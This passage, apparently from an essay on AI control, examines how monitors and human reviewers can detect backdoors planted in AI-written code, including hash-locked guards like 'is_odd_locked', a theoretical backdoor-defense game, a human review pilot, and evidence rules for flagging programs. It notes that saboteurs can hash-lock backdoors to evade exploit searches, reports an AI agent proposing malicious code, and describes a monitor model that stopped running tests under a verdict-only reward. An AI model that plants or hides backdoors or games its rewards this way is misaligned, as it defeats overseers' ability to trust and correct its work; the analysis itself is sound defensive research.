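For `is_odd_locked`, the description is "an even number whose hash is `Y`". The second factor is 1, since the function always returns True for such a number. The first factor depends on who supplies the inputs. If `x` is a random 256-bit number, the chance that it fits the description is around 1 in 2^256, and the backdoor is harmless. If the author kept the number and can send inputs to the program, the chance could be close to 1. The human can't tell from the code which case applies.

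Descriptions are easier to use for code than for models because the monitor can copy the guard from the program, whereas a trained model has no readable guard. The human can also test the second factor by running the version with a changed constant. But a false description does more damage in code review, where it is an accusation against the code's author, than in training, where it may only teach a model to avoid something harmless. Hubinger counts honest mistakes as acceptable behaviour, so the proposal was not meant to find every wrong output. A monitor that reports descriptions under the behavioural definition would report honest errors too.

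A description can also fit no input at all. Hubinger points out that RSA-2048 is known to have factors, so an input containing them must exist. But the post's other example is a model that misbehaves when it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In 2019, nobody knew whether such a proof existed, so the adversary couldn't even show that a bad input was possible. A guard that nobody can satisfy when the monitor reviews the code may also become satisfiable years later, if someone other than its author publishes the missing factors or proof.

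*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) disturbs a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) rather than its inputs. In one experiment, the researchers planted eight backdoors in an image classifier, then trained it further on clean images without using the triggers. Disturbing the activations gave a better balance between accuracy on clean images and resistance to the backdoors than disturbing the images did. This can help weaken a backdoor that nobody has found, but it doesn't provide evidence that one was there. The equivalent in ordinary code is to overwrite variables while the program runs, which can produce failures that no real input could cause.

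### Waiting for the trigger to arrive

Since using a locked backdoor means sending it the secret, a defender can also wait and judge each input as it arrives.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study this situation as a game.

1. An attacker chooses an ordinary function that answers 0 or 1, and the distribution from which its inputs come.
2. The rules of the game pick one input at random as the trigger.
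3. The attacker writes a second function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but agrees with the first function on all but a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the first function with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

They chose to have the defender judge inputs as they arrive, for two reasons. First, earlier work had used digital signatures to build backdoors that nobody can detect by examining a model without a particular input, so a defender who had to judge the model alone would sometimes be unable to detect the backdoor. Second, judging inputs is enough if the attacker can modify the model only once, because it is like letting the defender change the model again afterwards.

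The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could hide a backdoor too easily. The attacker must also commit to the first function before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that already has an exception at the trigger and "insert" a backdoor by removing that exception.

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the allowed functions are. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 999, all equally likely, and every allowed function answers 1 from some threshold upwards and 0 below it. To change the answer for one number, the attacker has to move the threshold past it, which also changes the answer for every number in between. If the attacker may change at most ten answers, the trigger must be one of the ten nearest numbers on either side of the threshold. At most 20 of the 1,000 numbers qualify, so the attacker has no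 legal move in at least 98% of games. If the attacker may instead use any program, a line like `if x == 354` can change only the answer for 354.

Christiano and colleagues measure flexibility with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the allowed functions can produce every possible pattern of outputs. Threshold functions have a VC dimension of 1. A defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every game if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. To win, the defender uses random examples to predict what a more normal function would output on the given input, repeats this several times, and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the actual output.

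Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no defender with realistic computing time can protect circuits of reasonable size. Ordinary programs with limits on input length and running time can be converted into such circuits, so the result also rules out a general guarantee for code. The proof relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but reveals almost nothing about how it works.

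`is_odd_locked` isn't obfuscated. Its author chose the trigger, so the game's rules don't cover it, but the monitor can see the guard and put an alarm behind it:

```python
def is_odd_watched(x):
    if sha256(x) == Y:        # the original guard
        record(x)             # an alarm in place of the payload
    return x % 2 == 1
```

This version returns the correct answer for every number. If someone sends an even number that opens the lock, the record then contains an exploit input for the original function that anyone can check. The human still has to trust that the monitor found every guard, because the alarm doesn't cover a second backdoor elsewhere. An empty record also proves little, because an attacker who suspects an alarm won't send the number.

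### Ninety seconds per program

The remaining option is to have a person read the code. This requires trusting that person's skill and attention, since no machine checks the verdict.

A small pilot in 2025 measured how well people spot backdoors in a hurry. Eleven participants each judged 20 short C++ programs, with 90 seconds for each program. They knew that about half of the programs contained a backdoor. The median participant was right on 12 of the 20 programs (60%), and someone who guessed every answer would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. With the best cut-off, ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a small AI model, would have been right on 69% of the programs. Letting participants see the model's analysis didn't improve the median result.

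The organisers blamed the time limit. They had wanted to test slow, expensive expert review but accidentally tested a quick scan. One of the most accurate participants didn't have time to read most of the problem descriptions. Some participants were also unfamiliar with C++ and did little better than guessing. The organisers expected people with plenty of time to be nearly perfect, but the pilot couldn't test that.

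The result is stronger evidence about tight schedules than about human ability, although a company whose reviewers handle twice as many changes as before may have similar schedules. Reading can also work well in practice. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a case in July 2026 in which a person read a code change proposed by an AI agent, recognised it as malicious and refused it.

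`is_odd_locked` would be an easy case because the hash is obviously out of place. In a large program with many legitimate hashes, the reader would have to understand what each one is for. A monitor can help by pointing to the suspicious line and stating which requirement, if any, it serves. The reader can then check that claim instead of reading the whole program.

### Two rules for 1,000 programs

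The human must also decide how much evidence to require before acting. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor examines 1,000 AI-written programs. Ten contain planted backdoors, and two of those backdoors are locked.

Under a strict rule, only an exploit input counts. If the monitor finds one for 65% of the eight backdoors that aren't locked, about the rate a good search agent achieves on ordinary mistakes, it catches about five. Under a loose rule, suspicion is enough for someone to rewrite the program. That might catch nine of the ten backdoors, but it would also mean rewriting 50 programs that have no backdoor.

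| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoors caught | about 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Locked backdoors caught | 0 of 2 | 1 or 2 of 2 |
| Honest programs rewritten on suspicion alone | 0 | 50 |

One compromise is to use the strict rule to assign blame and the loose rule to decide which programs run. Of the 59 programs flagged under the loose rule, 50 are honest, so blaming the author whenever a program is flagged would be wrong 85% of the time, but rewriting an honest program only wastes effort. The loose rule catches about four more backdoors than the strict rule and causes 50 unnecessary rewrites, or about 13 for each extra backdoor. Those rewrites are worthwhile if the program handles payments and AI can rewrite it easily, but not if a backdoor could do only minor harm, such as misplacing a button.

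SV-COMP's scoring resembles the strict rule. UNSW lists one point for a confirmed violation, none for "unknown" and minus 16 for reporting an error in a correct program. Reporting a violation therefore gains points on average only if the verifier is right more than 16 times out of 17 (about 94%). That standard is sensible for an accusation, but a monitor that used it to decide which programs may run would allow one it rated 90% likely to contain a backdoor.

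Even the strict rule is not enough to justify blame, because some honest programs have exploit inputs too. If 7% of the 990 honest programs have one and the monitor finds them all, those programs will outnumber the five planted backdoors it catches by about 14 to one. Blame should therefore require separate evidence of intent as well as an exploit input.

The strict rule also gives saboteurs a reason to lock their backdoors with a hash, because a search for exploit inputs can never catch them if they do. For a guard like the one in `is_odd_locked`, it would be reasonable to accept other evidence, such as a record showing that the author computed `Y` from an even number. Without such a record, an unexplained hash justifies an investigation but not a finding of guilt. The standard of proof might also depend on the consequences of blame. A person could lose their job, while a company that suspects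 an AI model could restrict what the model works on until it knows more.

A drawback of the loose rule is that rewriting can introduce new mistakes. If 7% of rewrites pass their tests but change the program's behaviour, as in Dristi and Dwyer's study, the 50 unnecessary rewrites would add three or four faulty programs. The rule removes about as many extra backdoors, although an accidental fault is usually less dangerous than one that an attacker knows how to trigger. Where possible, it is safer to delete the suspicious branch, rerun the tests and compare the two versions than to rewrite the whole program.

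Acting on suspicion also means that a faulty or tampered-with monitor could get a security check removed just by calling it suspicious. Whoever or whatever rewrites the code should therefore be independent of the monitor, and the monitor should have to name the lines it suspects. A limit on the number of rewrites would also help, since a monitor that faces no penalty for flagging programs may flag far too many.

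Finally, the monitor may stop looking for exploit inputs if suspicion alone achieves the same result. When Deng and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct verdicts, it almost stopped running tests. A company that uses both rules should keep rewarding the monitor for exploit inputs, even when the suspicious code is already gone.

The compromise needs safeguards to address these objections, but I don't think they are a reason to reject it, because either rule alone does worse at one of the two jobs.

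Whichever rule the company uses to remove the code, it should keep an untouched copy of the original program. If the alarm behind a locked guard later records the number that unlocks it, a human can run the original on that number and find out whether the code contains the backdoor that the monitor could only suspect.
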